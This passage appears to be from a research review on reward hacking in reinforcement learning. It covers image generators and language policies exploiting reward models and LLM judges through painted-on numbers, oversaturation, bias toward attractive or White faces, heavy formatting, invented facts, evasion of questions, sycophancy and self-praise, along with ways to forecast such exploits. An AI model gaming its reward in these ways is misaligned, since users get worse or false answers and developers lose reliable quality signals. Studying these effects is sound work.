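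Black and colleagues trained a generator on the scores of an automated prompt checker. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each picture, and a second model measured how well the description covered the prompt. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. Black and colleagues give this as an example and don't report how often it happened.

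They cited Goh and colleagues to explain the exploit, not to predict it. But the weakness was public before the training run and, unlike the creature words in the goblin case, was not identified from the run's results.

The CLIP finding plausibly applies to LLaVA, which gets its image features from a version of CLIP. Even without that connection, a model that describes pictures should be able to read writing in them, and "six turtles" is a natural description of a picture with those words at the top. Anyone could have checked for this weakness by pasting the requested number onto pictures with the wrong number of animals and scoring them again. A higher score would have revealed a misplaced preference with a clear direction.

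It would have been harder to predict whether the generator would learn the exploit. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what already appears in the samples, and the garbled words suggest that this generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, could barely render text. For it to learn the exploit, some samples had to contain letter-like shapes, and those shapes had to raise the score even when the words were misspelled. One could have estimated this by taking the generator's own samples for the same prompt and comparing the scores of those with and without such shapes.

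Whether writing appears in the pictures may also depend on the prompts. With the same checker and prompts about animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes, Black and colleagues report that the pictures matched the prompts better, and they don't mention any writing. At first the generator never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", but it improved by learning from related prompts. Perhaps it could not learn to count this way. The 2021 finding therefore justified a warning that writing might appear, especially for prompts the generator handled poorly, but not a confident forecast that it would.

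### One generator, four reward settings

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared different types of reward on the same generator. They used Janus-Pro, which builds a picture from discrete tokens instead of denoising it, and trained it for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

- HPS, a human preference model
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects
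- ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

The realism scores in the table are GPT-4o's ratings on the WISE benchmark. Before this training, the small version of Janus-Pro scored 0.36 and the large version scored 0.55.

| Reward | Typical pictures after training | Realism, small version | Realism, large version |
|---|---|---|---|
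| HPS | Vivid, oversaturated colors | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Grounding DINO | Simple scenes centered on the objects | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| ORM | Simple scenes centered on the objects | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Still oversaturated | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Each reward mostly improved scores of its own kind. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic score but made pictures match their prompts less closely. Its scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM did roughly the opposite, lowering aesthetic and preference scores.

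All four settings also produced structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the scorers penalize such artifacts, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with a clean picture and one with artifacts for the same prompt. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the clean picture scored higher, counting ties as half.

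| Scorer | Accuracy | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 68% | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 65% | 92 |
| Grounding DINO | 58% | 143 |
| ORM | 56% | 149 |
| HPS | 53% | 0 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 42% | 0 |

HPS did about as well as chance at scoring clean pictures above those with artifacts. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both pictures in most pairs the same score, but when the scores differed, the clean picture scored higher about three-quarters of the time. The aesthetic predictor gave the higher score to the picture with artifacts slightly more often than chance would explain.

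At least for HPS, Grounding DINO and ORM, training seems to leave artifacts in place because these scorers barely penalize them. This weaker claim fits the results of Hong and colleagues better than their own description of the artifacts as a loophole that the generator learned to exploit. A separate artifact score did not improve meaningfully during training, and realism rose in six of the eight runs. The oversaturated colors appeared only in the runs that used HPS, so they look more like the effect of a misplaced preference in that scorer. The pair test could have predicted that artifacts would remain, although Hong and colleagues designed it after seeing the artifacts.

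They then built the separate scorer, *ArtifactReward*, from only about 200 labeled pictures. It asks an existing vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probability of "no" as the score. The labeled pictures serve only to improve the wording of the question:

1. Find pictures that the model classifies wrongly with the current question.
2. Ask a language model to explain the errors and rewrite the question.
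3. Keep the versions that best predict the labels, and repeat.

The final question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. ArtifactReward was 80% accurate on the pairs. Adding it to HPS raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 for the small generator and from 0.47 to 0.66 for the large one. Ratings for beauty fell, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated color. The benchmarks used other models as judges, so these results don't show how much people would prefer the new pictures.

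### Changing one feature of a face

The most systematic controlled measurement of image reward models is in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026). The researchers used an image-editing network to change 40 attributes of 100 portraits, such as age or eyebrow shape, one at a time and by varying amounts. They scored the resulting 16,000 pictures and calculated how strongly each attribute correlated with the score.

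Attractiveness had the strongest correlation for four of the five human preference models: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. It came fourth for ImageReward, at 0.30. It was not among the top five for CLIP or the aesthetic predictor, neither of which was trained on choices between pictures.

Mannering and colleagues then trained one generator on HPSv2.1 and another on PickScore. A separate classifier rated both generators' faces as increasingly attractive. The faces also became younger and more female, which fits PickScore's correlations of 0.56 with youth and 0.51 with lipstick. The effect could override the prompt. When they optimized the starting noise of the generator PixArt-α for HPSv2.1 with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

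This is much closer to a forecast than testing one suspected feature, because the method ranked 40 attributes and the top one moved in the expected direction. But Mannering and colleagues were already looking for a bias towards attractiveness, and they didn't measure how all 40 attributes changed during training. Comparing the ranking by correlation with a ranking by change during training would test whether the correlations predict which attributes change most.

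Abdel Magid and colleagues found a similar match for race. They started from noise that produced people of different races for neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor", then optimized the noise to raise each scorer's score. According to a classifier, optimizing for HPS turned 89% of the non-White people White, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. On separate sets of pictures that differed mainly in race or gender, HPS and ImageReward gave White people the highest scores. When the researchers minimized the scores instead, non-White people mostly stayed non-White.

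They compared scores on the matched pictures only to explain the drift, but the comparison doesn't require a generator, so it could have been made before any optimization. One weakness is that the race classifier used CLIP features, as do several of the scorers, so optimization could have fooled the classifier too. But ImageReward, which is built on BLIP rather than CLIP, also showed a large effect, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

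### Color, sharpness and texture

Most evidence on simpler features comes from pictures made after training. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing parts of pictures, concluded that HPSv2 favors bright, vivid and detailed images and that PickScore favors the opposite. *HPSv3* (2025), which introduced the scorer of the same name, compared generators trained on four scorers and reported that the one trained on HPSv3 had the most natural saturation. But HPSv3 also has a color preference. In one example from *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), it scored a color picture above a black-and-white one, although the prompt asked for black and white. A generator trained on HPSv3 learned the same behavior.

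*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) measured how much a color change contributed to a gain in PickScore. Training on PickScore reduced color variation to 55% of its original level, but giving the original model's pictures the trained model's overall colors recovered only 8% of the gain. The muted colors may therefore be mostly a side effect of other changes that PickScore rewards, as the longer responses were in the earlier example with headers. A test that only changed the colors of pictures might have found a small effect on the score and failed to predict the large loss of color variation.

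Some developers already alter these features when they build scorers. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) scored pictures after adding noise, blur, color changes and distortions, but applied at least three changes at once and used the results as training data. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) randomly varied brightness, contrast and saturation and added noise while training a scorer on about 5 million human votes. This variation should make the scorer less likely to favor vivid colors. It may also make the scorer less sensitive to them, and then the scorer would not correct a generator that oversaturates pictures for some other reason.

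None of these studies changed saturation, sharpness, blur, added texture or a band of frequencies one at a time, measured the effect on the score, and then checked whether training moved the feature in the direction that raised the score. Such a test may exist elsewhere, but it doesn't seem to be standard practice. It would take little extra work for anyone who already plans to train a generator, and they could also use the generator's own samples to measure how each feature covaries with the score.

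### Score ceilings and weak scorers

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) proposes two general causes for these exploits. The first is that acceptable pictures can score higher for some prompts than for others, while training uses the same target for all prompts. When the target is higher than a good picture can score, the generator has to raise its score some other way. The second is that some scorers predict human preferences poorly, which leaves more shortcuts to exploit.

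Their formula doesn't support the first explanation as stated. They write the loss as

C − (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …),

where C is the shared target, the R's are scores and the w's are their weights. C is a constant, so it disappears from the gradient, and changing it would not affect training at all. The loss does keep rewarding higher scores after a picture has reached the best score an acceptable picture could get. The problem is therefore the lack of a stopping point, not a target that is too high for some prompts.

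A separate stopping point for each prompt might help, but their experiments suggest it is not enough. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four scorers and measured how often its pictures beat the original model's on all four. With one target shared across prompts, this happened for 12.4% to 13.4% of pictures, depending on the weights. Two simple methods with separate targets for each prompt reached 10.8% and 13.7%. The full method reached 17.1%, and ten annotators preferred its pictures to the original model's 76% of the time.

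The full method also has a vision-language model inspect the pictures during training, remove any scorer that seems to be causing damage, and restore an earlier version of the generator. Adding this step to a basic version of the method raised the share from 7.4% to 14.9%. The increase could mean that weak scorers are the main problem, or only that undoing bad training helps.

Score ceilings also can't explain the turtle example. Ba and colleagues count a picture as an exploit only if it scores higher than any acceptable picture for the same prompt. But a correct picture of six turtles and a picture of eight turtles with "six" written above them could get the same description and the same score. The generator would then have exploited the checker without scoring above the ceiling.

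The second explanation fits better, but a scorer's overall accuracy is a poor guide to which exploit to expect. On pairs of pictures that people had compared, accuracy was 60% for CLIP, 73% for HPS, and 88% for both ICT and HP, two scorers from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. Yet HPS caused oversaturated colors and vertical stripes by step 200, while CLIP was removed only at step 600, for blurring textures. HP, despite its higher accuracy, could also produce oversaturated colors, as well as artifacts along edges.

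It is also uncertain which scorer is responsible when judging from the pictures alone. For one prompt, experts blamed HPS for damage from step 200 onwards, but the average HPS score fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.224 at step 500. If the generator had been exploiting HPS, that score should have risen or at least stayed the same.

In a study with 47 participants, Mannering and colleagues found that people ranked attractive faces higher even when they were asked to judge only image quality and both faces were real photographs. A scorer that predicted those rankings perfectly would have the same bias toward attractive faces.

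## Forecasts for language reward models, fixed before training

The test that was missing for images is easier to run on text. A program can delete the headers from a response without changing anything else, so researchers can measure how much a reward model's score depends on headers, then train a policy and count the headers it writes. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2026 and fixed their forecasts before training.

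### Known preferences for length and formatting

Researchers have documented reward models' preference for long responses since at least 2023. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 responses and found that longer ones tended to score higher. In the same year, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described *overoptimization*, in which a policy's score from its reward model keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Prasann Singhal and colleagues then found that length correlates with people's choices in reward models' training data. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the preference for length is slight in the human data, and reinforcement learning greatly amplifies it.

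Longer answers may also be more complete, so a correlation between length and reward doesn't show that a reward model rewards length itself. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used *paired edits* to isolate individual features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). A language model rewrote each response to add one feature, such as a list. Because rewriting also changes other things, the model then rewrote the result to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. The reward models and LLM judges they tested chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time.

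A reward model's strong preference for a feature can match people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked people to compare 100 pairs for each feature. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of the pairs that tested structure, but on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness.

*Deletion* uses a fixed rule instead of a language model to remove a feature, such as the symbols that produce headers. Nothing else in the response changes, so the change in reward measures the feature's own effect, which was its weight in the earlier example. Deletion works only for features that a program can find and remove. It can't measure the effect of length, because shortening a response means deciding what to cut.

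*Style benchmarks* test whether style can outweigh correctness. RM-Bench, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes it, contains each answer in three styles, which are short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. Its hard examples pair a correct answer in a plainer style with a wrong answer in a more elaborate one, and its easy examples swap the styles. A reward model that relies on length or formatting does well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a similar benchmark of real votes in which people preferred a response even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

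We can't assume that a new reward model favors long responses, even though many earlier ones did. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on correct answers to math problems, which averaged 171 words, and on wordier versions of the same answers, which averaged 477. An older model was more likely to score a correct answer above a wrong one when the correct answer was wordy, while several newer models were less likely to. The newer models' developers had chosen the training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected.

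### Planting new prices

The forecasting experiment started from six policies trained in an earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026). Each policy was a copy of Qwen3, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained for 600 steps with a different random seed against a reward model of the same size. This reward model, the *proxy*, had learned from 3,000 pairs of responses. The policies' average response already contained about 16.5 headers or bold phrases and 15.5 list markers.

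Wang and colleagues wanted to change how much chosen features affected the proxy reward model's scores without otherwise changing the model. They retrained it on its original pairs and about 3,000 new ones. Most of the new pairs compared a response with a copy that had one feature deleted. The features were headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources.

They gave each pair a *soft label*, the probability that the original response wins, instead of marking one response as better. Suppose that the proxy scores a response 1 point higher with its headers than without them. Under the standard recipe, the version with headers then wins 73% of the time, so a label of 73% trains the new reward model to have the same gap. A label of 99.3% raises the gap by 4 points, to 5, and a label of 4.7% lowers it by 4 points, to −3.

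The researchers retrained one copy, the *placebo*, on unchanged labels only. Retraining can unintentionally change a reward model's scores, so they compared every edited reward model with the placebo.

The edits had smaller effects than designed. The intended change of 4 points is about 1.9 standard deviations of the proxy's scores, but on the policies' own responses, the proxy's reward for headers changed by only 0.45 to 0.87 standard deviations and its reward for list markers by 0.20 to 0.49. Wang and colleagues based their forecasts on the measured changes, so the shortfall did not distort them. They also required each change in these two rewards to have the intended direction and be at least three times as large as the accidental changes in the rewards for other features. On the policies' responses, 15 of the 16 changes met both conditions.

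Each of the four features could have a higher or a lower reward value, which gives 16 possible combinations. The researchers used eight, chosen so that they could separate the average effect of each feature from those of the other three. This *fractional factorial design* halves the number of runs, but it cannot distinguish the interaction between headers and list markers from the interaction between summaries and resource lists.

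Each of the six policies first trained for 50 steps against the placebo. Training then continued from there in nine runs of 200 steps, one with the placebo and one with each edited reward model, for 54 runs in total. All nine runs from the same policy used the same random seed and prompt order.

Before the first of these runs, the researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every policy and scored them with all the reward models. They then calculated two forecasts for every feature:

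- The covariance predictor uses the feature's covariance with the change in score between the placebo and the edited reward model, for responses to the same prompt.
- The price predictor multiplies the change in each price by the covariance between features, as in the earlier example with headers and length.

The sizes also depend on how far training goes, so Wang and colleagues fitted one multiplier per feature after the runs. They forecast the directions and the relative sizes across the edited reward models before training, but not the overall scale.

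### Forecast and outcome

Two of the eight edited reward models caused runaway growth in response length. Both increased the reward for summaries and reduced the reward for headers. By step 200, 48% of responses with one model and 30% with the other reached the limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 2% to 3% for the placebo. The plan excluded such runs from the main analysis.

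This exclusion did not favor the covariance predictor. With all eight reward models included, it explained 83% of the change, while the price predictor explained only 15%. But the exclusion rule depends on the outcome, so a developer could not know in advance which edits to exclude. For summaries, both reward models also had a larger planted change than first intended, because smaller changes had failed validation.

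The other six reward models and four priced features give 24 combinations. In 20 of them, the forecast had the same direction for all six policies. The covariance and price predictors both got the direction right in all 20 by steps 160 to 200, but they differed in how well they predicted the size of the change. The table shows the share of the change that each explained, where 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than predicting no change.

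| Feature | Covariance predictor | Price predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

Almost all of the gap comes from length. One edited reward model gave less reward for headers, list markers and summaries. Responses with more of these features tend to be longer, so the predictor based on the four feature rewards forecast that responses would shrink by 0.47 standard deviations. The covariance predictor forecast growth of 0.62, and responses grew by 1.28. Retraining had also changed how the reward model scored longer responses in ways that the four feature rewards did not capture. The covariance predictor includes such changes because it uses the whole difference in score.

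Measuring more effects on reward would have closed much of the gap between the two predictors. Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of ordinary content by deleting one random sentence from each response. Adding this effect raised the effect-based predictor's share from 50% to 73%, although it required fitting another multiplier. For the four measured features other than length, the two predictors were close, at 81% for covariance and 75% for effect on reward. In an unplanned comparison with a single multiplier for all four features, effect on reward did better than covariance, at 69% against 38%.

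The covariance predictor's lead also shrank in a repeat on three of the policies, in which every reward model started with the same spread of scores. Covariance explained 66% of the change, and price explained 59%. Covariance therefore has the clearest advantage when an edit changes something whose price nobody thought to measure.

Wang and colleagues separately tested the earlier formula for how the KL penalty's coefficient, β, limits a feature's change. They raised the reward for headers and list markers and trained for 400 steps at each of three values of β. Formatting initially increased at about the same rate at all three values, as the formula implies. The formula also implies that quadrupling β from 0.0025 to 0.01 would cut the eventual increase from 7.4 elements per response to about 1.9, but it fell only to 3.9.

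They suggest that training itself pulls the policy back toward its starting point, with an effect equivalent to adding about 0.0065 to β. This fits the results for price increases, but they had to estimate the extra term from completed runs. A developer who knows β can therefore forecast the initial speed better than the final level.

### Real upgrades and another algorithm

Developers are more likely to replace a reward model with a better one than to plant rewards or penalties in it. Wang and colleagues tested replacement by switching three of the policies from the proxy to one of three stronger reward models. Two were Qwen models trained on 20,000 and 80,000 pairs, and the third was a Llama model trained on 20,000. The researchers kept the multipliers from the factorial experiment, so this time they also fixed the absolute sizes of the predicted changes in advance.

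The covariance predictor got all seven stable directions right and explained 66% of the change. With multipliers refitted to the new runs, it explained 77%, compared with 30% for the price predictor. The largest miss was the number of headers under the Llama reward model, which rose about 3.5 times as much as forecast.

The forecast also worked with a different training algorithm. The main experiments used RLOO, which compares each response's score with the average for other responses to the same prompt. GRPO, a common alternative, also divides the difference by the standard deviation of that prompt's scores. Wang and colleagues adjusted the covariance in the same way before repeating the factorial runs on three policies. Their forecast correctly predicted all 22 stable directions and explained 75% of the change, compared with 55% for price.

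The 54 factorial runs took about 770 GPU-hours, while all the sampling, scoring and reward model training in the project took fewer than 100.

### Rent, the part of the score without quality behind it

A forecast that responses will contain more headers does not by itself predict an exploit. After all three upgrades, the policies wrote longer and more formatted responses, but stronger judges also rated those responses higher. To forecast quality, Wang and colleagues used *rent*, which is the proxy's score minus the gold reward, both measured in standard deviations. Their gold reward is the average score from two larger reward models that the policies did not train against. If the proxy's score rises by 1 and the gold reward by 0.4, rent rises by 0.6.

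*Rent-Seeking Language Models* introduced this measure and found that after 600 steps, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score was rent. Gold reward mostly leveled off instead of falling. The exploits depended on the reward model. Formatting accounted for 35% of the rent a Qwen policy gained when trained against the Qwen proxy, but at most 4% when trained against a Llama proxy.

The same study shows that insensitivity and misplaced preference can affect a policy very differently. The policies answered questions about nonexistent laws, novels and companies. On responses written before reinforcement learning, the Qwen proxy scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty, by 0.46 standard deviations for one starting policy and 0.73 for the other. The first policy invented details 83% of the time before training against this proxy and 97% afterward, while the second went from 95% to 100%.

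By contrast, neither proxy consistently scored responses higher or lower when they repeated a user's wrong suggestion, although gold reward was much lower for those that did. This insensitivity left a large rent in place, but the policies did not become noticeably more sycophantic. A behavior's rent is therefore a poor guide to whether it will spread.

Measuring the reward model's preferences before training also missed one exploit. The Llama proxy scored invented and honest answers about equally on the Qwen policy's early responses. A Qwen policy trained against this proxy learned to avoid answering, typically by explaining how to look the answer up. It left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10%. The proxy's preference for avoiding an answer could be measured only on responses the policy wrote after training.

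### How long the forecast lasts

If rent replaces the feature in the covariance formula, the forecast is the covariance between rent and the change in score. Computing it requires a gold reward but no list of features. Wang and colleagues used this forecast to rank the six edited reward models before training. They compared the rankings by *rank correlation*, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

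Over steps 20 to 30, the rank correlation between forecast and measured changes was 0.94 for rent and 0.89 for gold reward. The forecast for rent had only swapped the top two reward models. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation for rent was −0.77. The largest drop in rent was forecast for the reward model that lowered the reward for headers and raised it for list markers. Under that model, rent fell the most at first, by 0.029 standard deviations, but by the end it had risen by 0.232, more than under any other.

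A short pilot run would have been just as misleading, since the ranking observed at step 25 also had a rank correlation of −0.77 with the ranking at step 200. The proxy's score hardly changed between those steps, so nearly all of the late rise in rent came from falling gold reward. The reversal also appeared in the repeat with equal spreads of scores and under GRPO, with late rank correlations of −0.60 and −0.83 respectively.

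The forecasts for the real upgrades stayed accurate for longer. Wang and colleagues predicted that rent would fall under all three, most under the Qwen model trained on 80,000 pairs and least under the Llama model. The directions and the order were both correct at steps 20 to 30 and remained so at step 200. But with only three upgrades, a random ranking would match the true order one time in six. Early in training, the upgrades also changed rent more than the factorial edits did, which may have made their order more stable.

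Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the reversal after seeing it, so their explanation is exploratory. Rent rose most in the runs where the policy's KL divergence from its starting point most exceeded the placebo's. The policies moved furthest when the edit lowered the price of headers, which none of the real upgrades did. In a later test with hypotheses fixed in advance, policies again moved further after a price cut, but larger distances did not go with larger drops in gold reward. The distance may therefore accompany the loss of quality without causing it.

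Whatever the cause, the new rent did not come from the five features the researchers were tracking. They estimated how much rent was associated with each feature and applied those estimates to the observed changes in the features. By this calculation, rent should have fallen by 0.011 standard deviations on average, but it rose by 0.118. The feature forecasts remained accurate, but the policies lost quality in some other way.

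A retrospective test also applied the formula to 13 earlier changes to the reward, including length penalties and occasional checks against the gold reward. At step 100, the rank correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.97 for rent but only 0.40 for gold reward. A forecast can therefore accurately rank changes by how much they reduce the gap between proxy and gold reward, yet be a weak guide to which change produces the best responses.

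### A keyword that the reward models did not favor

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, May 2026) reports a case in which the reward assigned to a feature predicts the wrong direction of change. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer prompts containing the phrase "can you" in two ways. Some answers were helpful and repeatedly mentioned "AI", while others were poor or harmful and did not mention it. They then applied best-of-N selection using four public reward models that had not been used to create the policy.

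The first test was whether the reward models gave higher scores to answers containing the keyword "AI". For 1,000 prompts, another language model wrote two answers with similar content, one with "AI" and one without. All four reward models usually scored the version without "AI" higher, and none scored the version with it higher in more than 30% of pairs. Yet when these reward models selected among the policy's own answers, the keyword became more common in the selected answers as the pool grew.

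The table shows the average score of answers with the keyword minus that of answers without it. The four reward models use different scales, so only the signs can be compared between rows.

| Reward model | Matched answers | The policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | −4.5 | +31.1 |
| SARM | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | −1.6 | +6.5 |
| QRM | −0.4 | +1.0 |

The first column is in effect the price of the keyword. The second determines the covariance, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain. If a response either has a feature or lacks it, and a fraction p of the responses have it, the covariance is

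Cov(f, r) = p(1 − p) · (mean score with the feature − mean score without it).

The keyword appeared in about 19% of the policy's answers, so p(1 − p) is about 0.16. For Skywork-Reward, the covariance is then about 0.16 × 31.1, or roughly +5, which predicts that the keyword will spread. Using price alone gives 0.16 × (−4.5), or about −0.7, which predicts a decline. The sizes are only approximate because the averages pool different prompts, but the keyword did spread, as the positive covariance predicted.

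The predictor based on how the score changes when a feature is deleted could in principle get this right by including answer quality as another feature, just as it can predict length from the score change for headers. But no rule can delete quality from an answer and leave the rest unchanged. The covariance includes quality automatically, because the better answers are already in the sample and score higher.

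For best-of-N selection, Shapira and colleagues derive an exact formula. Let U be the fraction of the policy's responses to a prompt that score no higher than the one in question. The expected change in a feature f is

N · Cov(f, U^(N−1)).

As N grows, this depends increasingly on the highest-scoring responses. A feature that lowers the average score can therefore still spread if it is common among those few responses. The simple difference in averages would not show this.

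They also tested the simpler rule on sycophancy. For each prompt containing a user's false belief, they collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. Best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. They had measured the score differences on a separate model's responses, so the predictions did not use the responses they were tested on.

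The keyword case is also unusual because the reward models made no obvious errors. They preferred better answers, and the policy's better answers mentioned "AI", so even a perfect judge of quality might have made the same selections. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created this link between quality and the keyword, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. When they built another policy whose answers were about equally good with and without the keyword, selection did not make the keyword more common.

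### What the forecasts cover

The evidence from fixed forecasts comes mostly from one policy with 1.7 billion parameters and English prompts. Six random seeds make the results more reliable for that policy but don't show that the same formula works as well for a much larger one. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* found that formatting became 15 to 24 percentage points more common during preference training in three series of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. That is consistent with the small experiments, but nobody had forecast it from the models' samples.

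The forecasts in the main experiment also cover only the response to an edit. Comparing each run with the placebo removes any change that both reward models cause, so it would not show, for example, if both made a policy more likely to invent facts. Forecasting everything a policy will learn from a new reward model would require the feature's covariance with the full score, as in Shapira and colleagues' test, and a way to predict how that covariance changes during training.

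*SimHack* (2026) argues that the starting policy alone is not enough to predict when an exploit will become common, because the timing can vary widely between training setups that start from the same policy.

The covariance predictor doesn't need a price for each feature, but someone still has to name and detect the feature. The rent forecast doesn't require this, but it predicts only how much the gap in quality will grow, not what kind of responses will cause it.

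*Rent-Seeking Language Models* tried to find candidate features automatically. It collected 228 pairs of responses with nearly the same gold reward but very different proxy scores, then had a language model describe how the responses in each pair differed. Five kinds of feature appeared mainly in the responses with more rent, including lists, closing summaries and disclaimers. This narrows the search, but the candidates still need testing. In most cases, deleting the summaries increased rent, because the summaries added more to the gold reward than to the proxy score. Deleting everything the study's eight rules could detect removed only 6% to 30% of the rent that the policies gained through reinforcement learning.

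## Which planted judge biases a policy exploits, and when

The experiment with edited reward models predicted how far known features would move. But a critic usually has several weaknesses, and a policy may find some early and never find others. Researchers have studied which weaknesses a policy finds, and when, mostly with LLM judges, because it is easy to give a judge a weakness of a known size.

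### Training against a written rubric

For tasks such as giving medical advice, developers can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good response. The criteria for a question about a child's fever might include asking the child's age and naming the symptoms that need urgent care. An LLM judge scores each response against the rubric, and the score is the reward.

A judge can give credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one policy trained against GPT-4o-mini and another against GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive judge. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions, the first policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The second kept improving until training ended. The first policy evidently exploited something in the weaker judge, but a real judge has many preferences,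 so it is hard to tell which one caused the decline.

### CHERRL's eight settings

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one preference at a time. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges based on the same model, Qwen3.5-27B. A "clean" judge scores the response against the rubric, from 0 to 1. A "biased" judge only checks whether the response has one chosen feature. The reward is

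clean score + α · b,

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. In the main runs α was 0.5, so the feature was worth half of a perfect rubric score, however bad the response was. There were four kinds of feature:

- Lexical: particular words, such as "empower" in one dataset and "feel free" in the other
- Tone: blessing phrases
- Self-praise: statements that the response is good or meets the requirements
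- Format: a set structure, such as exactly three sections

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions with detailed constraints. They date the onset of exploitation to the first step at which the feature the judge is biased toward is common both among all responses and among those with the highest rewards. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds for "common" and took the step that came up most often. The thresholds for all responses correspond to about 16% to 24% of them having the feature.

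| Dataset | Bias | Onset (step) | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | None | – | Not reported |
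| HealthBench | Format | None | – | Not reported |

The bonus was the same in all eight settings, yet the policy exploited the bias in only six of them, and the onsets differed by a factor of seven. The size of the judge's preference therefore can't explain the differences. The kind of feature can't fully explain them either, because the policy exploited tone within 70 steps on HealthBench but not at all on VerInstruct.

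The self-praise bonus did the most damage despite its late onset. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the policy trained on VerInstruct scored 33.3 without any bonus, 27.3 with either the lexical or the format bonus, and 23.7 with the self-praise bonus. Self-praise also caused the largest drop on HealthBench, from 47.4 to 36.1.

The clean judge is also an LLM, so its score is only a proxy for quality. Two of the researchers scored responses from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. This agreement is reassuring for ordinary responses, but less so for responses that training has optimized. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to write adversarial responses, which also earned high scores from the stronger "gold" judge.

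### The odds ratio between a bias and success

Wang and colleagues propose that a policy discovers a bias sooner if the feature tends to appear in responses that also do the task well. They measure this with an *odds ratio*, counting a response as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. Suppose that 1,000 responses divide as follows:

| | Successful | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| With self-praise | 20 | 60 |
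| Without self-praise | 380 | 540 |

The odds of self-praise are 20/380 (about 0.053) among successful responses and 60/540 (about 0.111) among unsuccessful ones, which gives an odds ratio of 0.053/0.111, or about 0.47. When the ratio is below 1, rewarding good responses also tends to make self-praise rarer, so the bonus has to outweigh that effect. When it is above 1, the rubric and the bonus both tend to make self-praise more common.

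Across the six exploited settings, the rank correlation between the odds ratio and the onset is −0.83, so higher ratios mostly went with earlier onsets. But much of this correlation comes from the two self-praise runs, which had the lowest ratios and the latest onsets. Among the other four runs, the correlation is only −0.4.

Further runs with different bonuses weaken the case. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with α at 0.3 and 1.0:

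| α | Format: odds ratio | Format: onset | Lexical: odds ratio | Lexical: onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 316 | 0.79 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 301 | 0.91 | 91 |
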